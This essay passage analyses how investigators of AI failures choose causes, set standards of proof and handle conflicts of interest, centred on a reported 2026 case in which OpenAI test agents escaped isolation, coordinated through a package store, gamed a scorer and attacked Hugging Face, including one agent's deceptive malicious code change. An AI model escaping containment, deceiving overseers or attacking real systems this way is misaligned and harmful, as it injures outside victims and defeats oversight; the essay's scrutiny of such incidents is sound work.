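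It is also unclear whether an agent's decision to attack counts as a voluntary action. If it does, Hart and Honoré's principles make it a natural place to end the search for causes, and the developer's safeguards become part of the background, like the oxygen in a fire. Their principles do also cover people who carelessly give someone else the opportunity to do harm. If the decision isn't a voluntary action, the search continues to the people who trained the agent and were supposed to contain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*, legal responsibility very often depends on showing that a specific action caused a specific harm, so the answer could be worth a lot of money to a developer.

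Even people who agree that norms should guide the choice of cause may apply different kinds. Statistical norms describe what usually happens, prescriptive norms what people ought to do, and norms of proper functioning how a thing is meant to work. In the Hugging Face case, each kind points to a different cause. It was statistically unusual for hundreds of agents to team up, the agents breached a prescriptive norm by breaking their instructions, and a test with impossible tasks does not function properly.

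Some philosophers reply that selection has nothing to do with causation itself. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called picking out one of them "invidious discrimination". More recently, *Norms in Actual Causation* accepts that norms influence people's judgments but argues that the evidence better supports an analysis of causation without norms.

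If this is right, a finding such as "the attack would have failed if this route had been closed" can be a plain statement of fact, so investigators have good reason to write their findings in this form. This solves only part of the problem, because someone still has to choose which true statements to include in the report and which to put first.

Investigators may make some of that choice when they adopt a method, before they look at any evidence. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, examines eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual is based on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight use what the paper calls complex linear models, and they generally cover people, technology, organisation and information. The paper concludes that the causes investigators find reflect these assumptions,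 and that those causes then typically become the specific problems to fix. Because it compares manuals rather than investigations, it can't show how much two teams using different manuals would disagree about the same accident. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, warns in its safety material that accident models are rarely visible or explicitly recognised.

An inquiry's list of questions can have the same effect as a manual. METR's August inquiry had seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour. METR answered, with good evidence, that it did. None of the seven was about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which METR openly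 said was out of scope. A reader who sees a finding about the benchmark and none about the safeguards could easily conclude that the benchmark mattered more.

### One break-in, four accounts

People have explained the Hugging Face attack in at least four ways, and each explanation has some evidence behind it.

The basic facts are largely undisputed. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. By then some of them had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings that count as proof of success. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any string obtained by cheating. METR concluded that they attacked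 mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

**The model's motives.** According to METR, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. If the motives are the problem, OpenAI needs a model that does not want to join such an attack. This account suits alignment researchers, including METR, and people who want AI development to slow down, since nobody can reliably fix a model's motives. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. But the account could help a developer in court if a judge decides that nobody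 could have predicted what the model would want.

Some evidence suggests that the motives depended on the setting. OpenAI's technical report states that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can drop more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is more reassuring for ChatGPT's customers than for anyone exposed to OpenAI's internal tests.

OpenAI also examined how the models had learned this behavior and found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which made it more likely to do the same again.

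OpenAI did the training, so this explanation favours its critics, and perhaps rivals who can claim to train their models more carefully. OpenAI's version is less damaging to the company because it adds that all current frontier language models cheat to some extent, which presents a fault in one company's training as a problem for the whole industry. METR could not say which version was fairer because how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

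ExploitGym's creators estimate that they unintentionally made roughly 30–40% of its target programs impossible to break into through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the message board, but it doesn't explain why they attacked a company instead of reporting that they were stuck.

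This is probably the most convenient account for OpenAI, because other people wrote the test and replacing it is much cheaper than retraining a model. It is less convenient for ExploitGym's creators, who could fairly reply that OpenAI decided how to run the test and how long to let the agents keep trying.

**Weak containment.** On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board and as a way into the network, but the responders on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the store had broken down, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI later traced this to agents. The company took the store offline, made some fixes and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents found another way out the next day.

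This account favours Hugging Face and public officials, who have more experience with careless companies than with badly motivated models. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena over what it called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California sued in November, and Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

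All four accounts could be true together. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The two sides can agree on everything that happened after the alert of June 27, even though this sounds like the opposite of "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can point out that its leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board, and California can reply that they should have. OpenAI's list also leaves out containment and training, which the same report discusses at length elsewhere, so people who read only that sentence will get a milder account than those who read the whole report.

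The attack also depended on security flaws at Hugging Face. These flaws belong in the causal structure alongside the other causes, but few people would put them in a headline, because most of us hold another norm, probably a good one, against blaming the victim of a break-in.

An investigator can make the selection less arbitrary by stating its purpose in advance. Hitchcock and Knobe mention the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal that the cause is whoever could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. If the investigator announces this rule, other people can check whether she followed it. Under the rule, the response to the June 27 alert is a strong candidate, since OpenAI would have lost only some testing time by stopping the run, whereas nobody knows what it would cost to train a model that never cheats. But stopping alone might not have been enough. OpenAI paused some evaluations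 in early July, and the attack happened after those evaluations restarted, so a useful pause would have had to last until someone understood the message board.

Choosing the purpose of an investigation is a value judgment. An investigator who wants to compensate Hugging Face may select different causes from one who wants to learn how training produces cheating. Stating the purpose at least lets readers see which aim guided the selection.

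### How sure an investigator must be

Investigators must also decide how much evidence is enough to assert a finding. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot do this without value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

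Suppose an investigator has to decide whether to report that a developer's training taught its model to break out of tests. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that this is true. Let C1 be the cost of a false accusation and C2 the cost of missing a real fault. If the investigator reports the fault, the expected cost is (1 − p)C1. If she leaves it out, the expected cost is pC2. She should report it when

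(1 − p)C1 < pC2, or p > C1/(C1 + C2).

An investigator who thinks a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false accusation has a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Another, who thinks a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed fault, has a threshold of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the evidence puts the probability of a fault at 0.5, the first investigator reports it and the second does not, even though they agree about the evidence and neither needs a stake in the result. The second investigator would report the fault if she had new evidence that was more than four times as likely if the fault is real as if it isn't.

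The same calculation can include METR's worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. If K is the size of this harm, which arises even when the report is correct, the threshold becomes (C1 + K)/(C1 + C2). A K of 3 raises the first investigator's threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. She then leaves out faults she would otherwise have reported, even though her view of the evidence has not changed.

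Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A court, an insurer and the developer's engineers may all use the same finding, but a mistake would have different consequences for each, so no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all. If the two investigators followed Jeffrey's advice, both would write "50%" and their reports would agree.

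This is good advice when investigators can follow it, but it doesn't remove all value judgments. Rudner had already pointed out that someone who reports a probability of 50% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 50%. There may also be no agreed way to calculate the probability that training caused a particular attack.

Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), added that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a set of slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin. Pathologists evaluated the slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Any probability calculated from those counts depends on the pathologists' decisions about borderline cases.

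METR had to make a similar choice about how strict its criteria should be. An AI classifier found that at least 20% of the agents in its data had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. The stricter criteria miss more real cases and the looser ones raise more false alarms, so the choice depends partly on which error seems worse.

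Gregor Betz made another reply in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range, such as "at least 20%", or by reporting only that something is possible. The chance of error is then so small that nobody has to weigh the consequences of one mistake against those of another.

Allowing the two investigators to write "undetermined" reduces their disagreement but doesn't end it. Suppose both assign that answer a loss of 0.3, whether or not the fault is real. The first investigator now reports a fault when the probability is above 0.7 and clears the developer when it is below about 0.03. The second reports a fault above 0.925 and clears the developer below 0.3. At 0.5 they both write "undetermined", and there is no longer any probability at which one reports a fault and the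 other clears the developer. They still disagree at 0.8, where the first reports a fault and the second writes "undetermined".

The figure of 0.3 for an undetermined finding is also a value judgment. A victim waiting for compensation might set it much higher, and if it is high enough, the investigators contradict each other again. Hedged reports can also be too vague to act on, and institutions sometimes require a firmer answer, as when accident boards have to state a "probable cause".

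Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. This rule seems more workable than a ban on values. Under it, an investigator who fears catastrophe may report a fault she considers 10% likely, but she may not raise her estimate to 50% to make the developer more careful.

### Bias without a stake

People can misread evidence in one direction even when they gain nothing by it. The psychologist Itiel Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian studied this with evidence from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One of the assailants had testified against other suspects in return for a lighter sentence. His testimony was admissible only with corroboration, so a DNA mixture from the victim became critical. The analysts on the case concluded that one suspect "cannot be excluded" as a contributor.

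Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, gave the same DNA data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. The analysts worked in an accredited government laboratory and had nine years of experience on average. One agreed that the suspect could not be excluded, four found the evidence inconclusive, and 12 excluded him.

The results clearly show that experts can disagree about the same data, since these 17 worked in the same laboratory and followed the same guidelines. They are weaker evidence that the story biased the original analysts. One of the 17 reached the original conclusion without hearing any story, so perhaps the original analysts read mixtures the way that analyst does. *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX13)*, an analysis of a 2013 exercise, reports large variation in interpretation between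 and within laboratories, which makes this explanation more plausible. A better test would randomly assign analysts to hear the story or not.

Dror and Hampikian write only that the context may have influenced the interpretation, and that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. They also cite earlier fingerprint research in which the same experts sometimes reached different conclusions about identical prints when the context changed, for instance when they heard that the suspect had confessed. The effect seems to be strongest when the evidence is ambiguous.

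Reporting numbers instead of verdicts may not help much. Dror and Hampikian describe an exercise in which laboratories calculated statistics for the same DNA profiles from the same data. The results ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.18 quadrillion, a nearly three-billion-fold difference. This is a practical problem for Jeffrey's proposal, because readers who receive only one of those numbers cannot tell how much it depends on who calculated it.

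Agents' transcripts are often ambiguous too. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with an innocent-looking description. METR's first AI reader did not state clearly that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Human experts hired by one side in a dispute tend to favour that side. Neither AI reader had been hired in this way, but both still judged the agent too leniently.

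The standard remedy is blinding, which means withholding information that analysts don't need and that could bias them. In forensic DNA work, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a version called sequential unmasking. Analysts first interpret the crime scene sample and write down their conclusions, and only then see the suspect's profile. If they change their minds afterwards, the written record shows it.

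Investigators of AI failures could borrow this fairly directly. One person could assemble the transcripts and remove the developer's own diagnosis. Others would then judge what the agent did, whether it knew its target was real and whether it tried to deceive anyone. They would write down their answers before reading the developer's account or interviewing staff. It would also help to mix in transcripts from ordinary runs without telling the readers which are which. If the readers find "sabotage" in many of the ordinary runs, their findings about the incident deserve less trust.

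Anthropic's September experiment was a bit like this, because the copies of its model did not see the original model's reasoning. METR's investigators were partly blinded by accident, since they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. But they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly about those researchers' impressions of the agents. The investigators needed such conversations to understand the data, so the practical safeguard would have been to record their own first impressions beforehand.

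Blinding has limits. A specialist will recognize a transcript from the most famous AI incident of the year, and removing context can also remove evidence. For example, an agent that attacks a real server after its developer told it that it had no internet access may have made an honest mistake, and a reader who doesn't know what it was told will judge it too harshly. Someone therefore has to decide which facts readers need, and that person should not be the developer's advocate.

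### Which kind of neutrality survives

A complete report cannot be free of value judgments, because investigators have to choose which questions to ask, which causes to report and what standard of proof to apply. Individual findings can be nearly free of them. For example, "The agents used this route" is true or false regardless of who reports it, and readers with different values can use it.

An account of causes can't be expected to satisfy all sides when one is suing the other. If a report needed everyone's consent, whoever had the most to lose could block it. The parties might still agree on the questions and the standard of proof before the evidence comes in, when none of them knows whom those choices will hurt. After an AI failure, they would have to agree very early, because the developer usually sees the evidence first.

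Having no stake in the outcome is valuable, but it would not have resolved the disagreement between the investigators with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8, or the disagreement among the 17 DNA analysts.

Equal treatment is the most defensible form of neutrality, and outsiders can check it by swapping the parties' names. If an investigator asks whether somebody else's benchmark contributed to an attack, she should also ask whether the developer's safeguards did. METR's August inquiry fails this test because of the scope it agreed with OpenAI, no matter how fairly the investigators weighed the evidence within that scope. If an investigator accepts "our staff misjudged the alert" from the developer, she should also accept it from a contractor with equally good evidence.

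The swap works less well when one party has kept far better records than another. An investigator has far more chances to find a fault in a developer that saves every transcript than in a contractor that deletes its logs after a week. If she reports every fault above the same threshold, the more careful record-keeper may look worse. She can reduce this unfairness by stating how much evidence she had about each party and treating missing logs as a finding about the party that should have kept them.

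## How payment and prior involvement affect findings

An investigator who fully intends to treat everyone alike may still hope that the developer will hire her again. Suppose a firm investigates failures for a developer, and its contract, worth $1 million a year, is about to come up for renewal for another five years. A report that blames the developer would lower the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. Writing it therefore costs the firm, on average,

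0.4 × $1 million × 5 = $2 million.

The firm can avoid this $2 million cost by shading the report, which means making it milder than the evidence supports. If outsiders detect shading one time in ten, a firm that cares only about money will shade unless detection would cost it more than $20 million ($2 million ÷ 0.1).

In general, let d be the fall in the chance of renewal after an adverse report, v the yearly fee, n the number of years, q the chance of detection and F the penalty. Shading doesn't pay if

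qF > dvn.

Different remedies change different terms:

| Remedy | Term | Effect in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on fees from any one client, at $200,000 a year | v | A penalty above $4 million is enough |
| Ban on rehiring, or an outside body that picks the investigator | d | The firm has nothing to lose with this client |
| Second team that rechecks half of all reports | q | A penalty above $4 million is enough, if the second team never misses |
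| Fines, or loss of a licence | F | Works only if the firm has that much to lose |

A firm worth $5 million can lose at most $5 million, even if the legal penalty is $20 million. To deter it from slanting a report, the chance of detection would have to be above 40%. That is hard to achieve after an AI failure, because the developer holds most of the evidence that would expose the slant.

The example exaggerates the pressure by counting fees instead of profit. At a 20% profit margin, the firm would risk only $400,000. The example also assumes that the investigators have no conscience, though most do. It therefore matters how people in this position actually behave.

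### Experiments on auditors and expert witnesses

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules barred a plant from keeping the same auditor for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the cost of taking the readings properly, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them.

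In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly put about half of 473 plants under a different auditing system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

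Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates from boiler chimneys. When the researchers rechecked, they found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by roughly 80%, to about 5%. Plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest plants made the biggest reductions.

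Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two systems, they still found more truthful reporting when the plant did not choose and pay the auditor. A few dishonest firms therefore can't explain the result.

The trial introduced random assignment, higher pay, rechecks and bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Someone could also go back to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure again. Investigators of AI failures mostly lack that advantage. A second team can reread an AI agent's transcript, but it has no instrument to check whether the first team was right about why the agent attacked.

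Auditors who invent a reading do so knowingly, and most investigators of AI failures would never do that, but experts who are trying to be fair can also lean towards the side that hired them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. They recruited these experienced experts by offering a two-day training workshop in exchange for paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

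The experts scored each offender's risk on two standard instruments. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

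That was the largest effect, but comparing two sides cannot show which was further from the truth. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much stronger on the more subjective of the two instruments. This is a concern for investigations of AI agents, where the most contested findings are about what an agent knew or intended.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found a smaller effect among financial auditors. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult accounting problems. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors in the company group approved 29% of its proposed accounts, compared with 21% in the investor group.

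The reported statistics put the true difference anywhere from about half a point to 15 points, so its size is very uncertain. The conditions probably didn't favour a large effect, because the cases were hypothetical and nobody had to justify an answer to a client. The consent form was also titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after being convicted of obstructing justice.

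In another experiment, Moore and colleagues had volunteers act as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictional company. The agents gave a public valuation, which both sides saw, and a private one, which earned them a bonus if it came close to neutral experts' estimate. Across their experiments, the researchers found that bias carried over from public statements to private judgments, even though participants had a reason to be accurate in private. They concluded that people believed their own biased valuations. The bonus was only $3, so a larger one might have made participants try harder to be accurate.

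If investigators can soften a report without realizing it, fines have a serious weakness, because they deter only people who know they are doing it. Someone who sincerely believes a mild account will see no reason to change it and may resent the suggestion. Removing the investigator's reason to want a mild account could help with both deliberate and unintentional softening.

### Drug trials and bond ratings

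Medicine has by far the most evidence on how funding affects findings. A 2012 review by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome. The figure, based on 48 earlier comparisons, appears in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. A 2017 update drew on 75 comparisons of more than 8,000 trials and found similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

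The 2012 review found no difference between the two groups in risk of bias, a standard measure of how well researchers ran a trial. One possible explanation for the gap was that researchers in industry-funded trials drew conclusions their data did not support. Someone who checks an investigator's methods but not whether the results support the conclusions could easily miss this.

Sponsors were not randomly assigned to these trials, however, and a drug company may simply pay for trials it expects to succeed. The size of the gap also varies between fields. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, which is easy to misread as almost a tripling of the chance of a favourable result.

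Some reviews find no significant effect. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found a link between industry money and positive results and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre, though its numbers fit the Cochrane result quite well. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 (80%) reached positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials (64%) with other funding, a ratio of 1.26. With only 11 trials in the second group, the review had little chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

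Bond ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. Investors use ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

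Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. It occurred only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees. That pattern is hard to explain unless payment affected the ratings.

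The higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The proposed explanation is that companies share more information with agencies they have contracts with.

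The best argument for letting a developer choose and pay its own investigator is probably that the developer may give confidential transcripts to a firm it trusts and refuse them to a stranger. A paid investigator could know more and still be too lenient. But an investigator could also get records without a contract with the developer if a law required the developer to produce them.

Changing who pays for an investigation can reverse the bias instead of removing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which investors paid for credit ratings and their preferences biased the results, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the effect. If the victims of an AI failure paid for an investigation, it might be too hard on the developer.

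### Would reputation keep investigators honest?

Many people in the ratings business have argued that the conflict is harmless because an agency depends on investors' trust and no single fee is worth losing it. In the formula, the loss of other clients is part of the penalty F. Suppose the investigation firm has $30 million of other business that it would lose if caught shading its findings. If the chance of detection is one in ten, its expected loss from shading is $3 million, more than the $2 million it stands to gain.

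This works if the other clients want accurate reports. In Gujarat many did not, so an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency. The argument also requires a reasonable chance that inaccurate reports will be detected. Investors eventually find out whether a bond defaults, but nobody may ever find out whether a report on an AI failure left out the main cause. Even for bonds, the evidence is against relying on reputation alone. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the argument but cites several studies that found that the payment system affects the level of ratings.

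### What is known about AI investigators

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether payment changes the findings of people who evaluate AI systems or investigate their failures. Results from other fields make such an effect likely, but we can't infer its size from them.

Researchers could copy Murrie's experiment quite cheaply by giving experienced evaluators the same incident transcripts, telling half of them that the developer had hired them and the other half that the victim had, and comparing their findings. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the largest in Murrie's study, they would need about 22 evaluators in each group. For an effect half that size, they would need nearly 90 in each group, which could be hard to recruit in a field this small.

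The evidence so far consists of individual cases, and the best-known paid investigation produced a harsh report. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators, and Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise published the results in January 2024.

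Cruise paid for an investigation that was clearly critical of it. Exponent found that the taxi's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, which is why the car tried to pull over. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

The circumstances, though, made it unusually easy for the investigators to be candid. California had suspended Cruise's permits, so the company badly needed a report that regulators would believe, and a mild one would have been of little use. The chief executive had already resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine other executives, so much of the blame fell on people who had left. In the formula's terms, an adverse report may not have reduced the investigators' chance of more work at all.

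The law firm also reached one conclusion that suited its client, finding that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or staff had tried to mislead regulators. In November 2024, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This suggests that investigators can be tough on management and still too lenient on the question with the greatest legal consequences. It doesn't prove that Quinn Emanuel slanted its finding, since prosecutors may have had other evidence and companies settle for many reasons.

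### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of the funding only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about it either.

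One of Epoch's leaders, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether it had kept that promise.

Epoch responded by preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. On its *Funders* page, it also now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. The page shows that OpenAI has remained a client, with two further FrontierMath contracts in 2026, so readers can take the continuing relationship into account.

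Despite OpenAI's funding, Epoch published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI had. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of the model and reported a score of about 10%, while OpenAI had announced more than 25% for an earlier version. The versions, the computing power and the set of problems differed, so Epoch's result did not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

Epoch also has a financial interest in AI's success, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It defends this as insurance, since the shares will pay off in the situations where its work matters most. That may be good financial planning, but it would be hard to defend an accident investigator owning airline shares on the same grounds.

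### Free credits, donors and job offers

METR has not accepted fees or other funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

METR does accept a large amount of free model use, as it did for the Hugging Face inquiry. The same post listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. In the formula, these credits belong in v along with fees, since a developer can stop providing them after an adverse report. Credits can't pay salaries, but losing them would still harm an evaluator that has built its research around them.

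METR's finances should make that threat weaker than it used to be. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Losing $2 million in credits would be unpleasant but survivable, and METR could buy ordinary access to released models. But donations can't buy access to unreleased models, so a developer can still pressure an evaluator that doesn't need its money.

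Donors may have financial stakes in AI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. He suggests that we would be suspicious if oil companies' investors paid for an organisation called "Cleaner Futures" to check on BP and Shell. Because the public also has to trust the arrangement, he thinks it misses the point to reply that some of these investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles.

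This is a fair criticism of appearances, but it is less clear which way donors' money would bias the findings. Many people who fund AI safety work are worried about catastrophe, and a nonprofit that depends on them may find it easier to raise money when AI looks dangerous. A donor with a financial reason to prefer mild findings could also hold a sincere belief that favours alarming ones.

A donor's influence also depends on its share of the budget. Epoch lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, and roughly 96% of that comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Even if Epoch refused all money from developers, it might still find it very hard to publish something its main donor disliked. No evidence suggests that Coefficient Giving has ever asked for a different result, but needing to renew a grant creates the same kind of incentive as needing to renew a contract.

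Individual investigators can have more at stake than their employers. Suppose a developer might offer an investigator a job that pays $500,000 a year more than her current job, and where she would expect to stay for four years. If a harsh report lowered her chance of getting the offer by ten percentage points, writing the report would cost her $200,000 on average. A rule against her employer taking fees wouldn't change this.

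*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company in autumn 2026. METR's published checklist follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations. AEF-1's question about conflicts covers only team members who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation, so METR could correctly answer "No". It also misses people who have just left a developer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

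### Products and shareholders

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to carry out an assessment at OpenAI without payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two organisations also intend to follow it with a larger assessment in 2027, whose details they have not settled. That second assessment may depend on how the first one goes, much as a contract renewal would. Some assessors also have products to sell, and Transluce offers one called Docent, which analyses the behaviour of AI agents.

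An assessor that sells monitoring software has reasons to be too harsh and reasons to be too lenient. A finding that developers monitor their agents badly would help sell the software to everyone else. But if the developer under investigation is a likely customer, the seller may not want to embarrass it. Knowing that an assessor has a commercial interest therefore isn't enough to predict its bias, and a useful disclosure would include who buys the product.

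A rating agency's shareholders can also influence its ratings. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) studied the ten years after Moody's became a listed company, when two investors held about 23.5% of it. Moody's rated companies' bonds more favourably than S&P did when those two investors had important stakes in the companies. The gap grew with the size and duration of the stakes, and better information at Moody's could not explain it.

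The closest parallel in AI is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the stake alone would not rule out the arrangement. He also notes that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

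If Goodfire followed the pattern at Moody's, it would go easy on Anthropic. The study of Moody's doesn't show whether it would also be too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. American heart specialists take the possibility of bias against a rival seriously when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

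Some officials and executives want to look beyond the existing evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that people in the White House and at AI companies consider some of these evaluators too close to the top developers. Businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. Their staff might have fewer personal ties to the developers, but using them would bring back the fees that METR refuses.

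### When the investigator's own test is part of the failure

Rules about money do not address the conflict of interest of an evaluator that helped cause the incident. Several of the incidents of 2026 began inside tests, so any investigation of them has to cover the people who designed and ran those tests.

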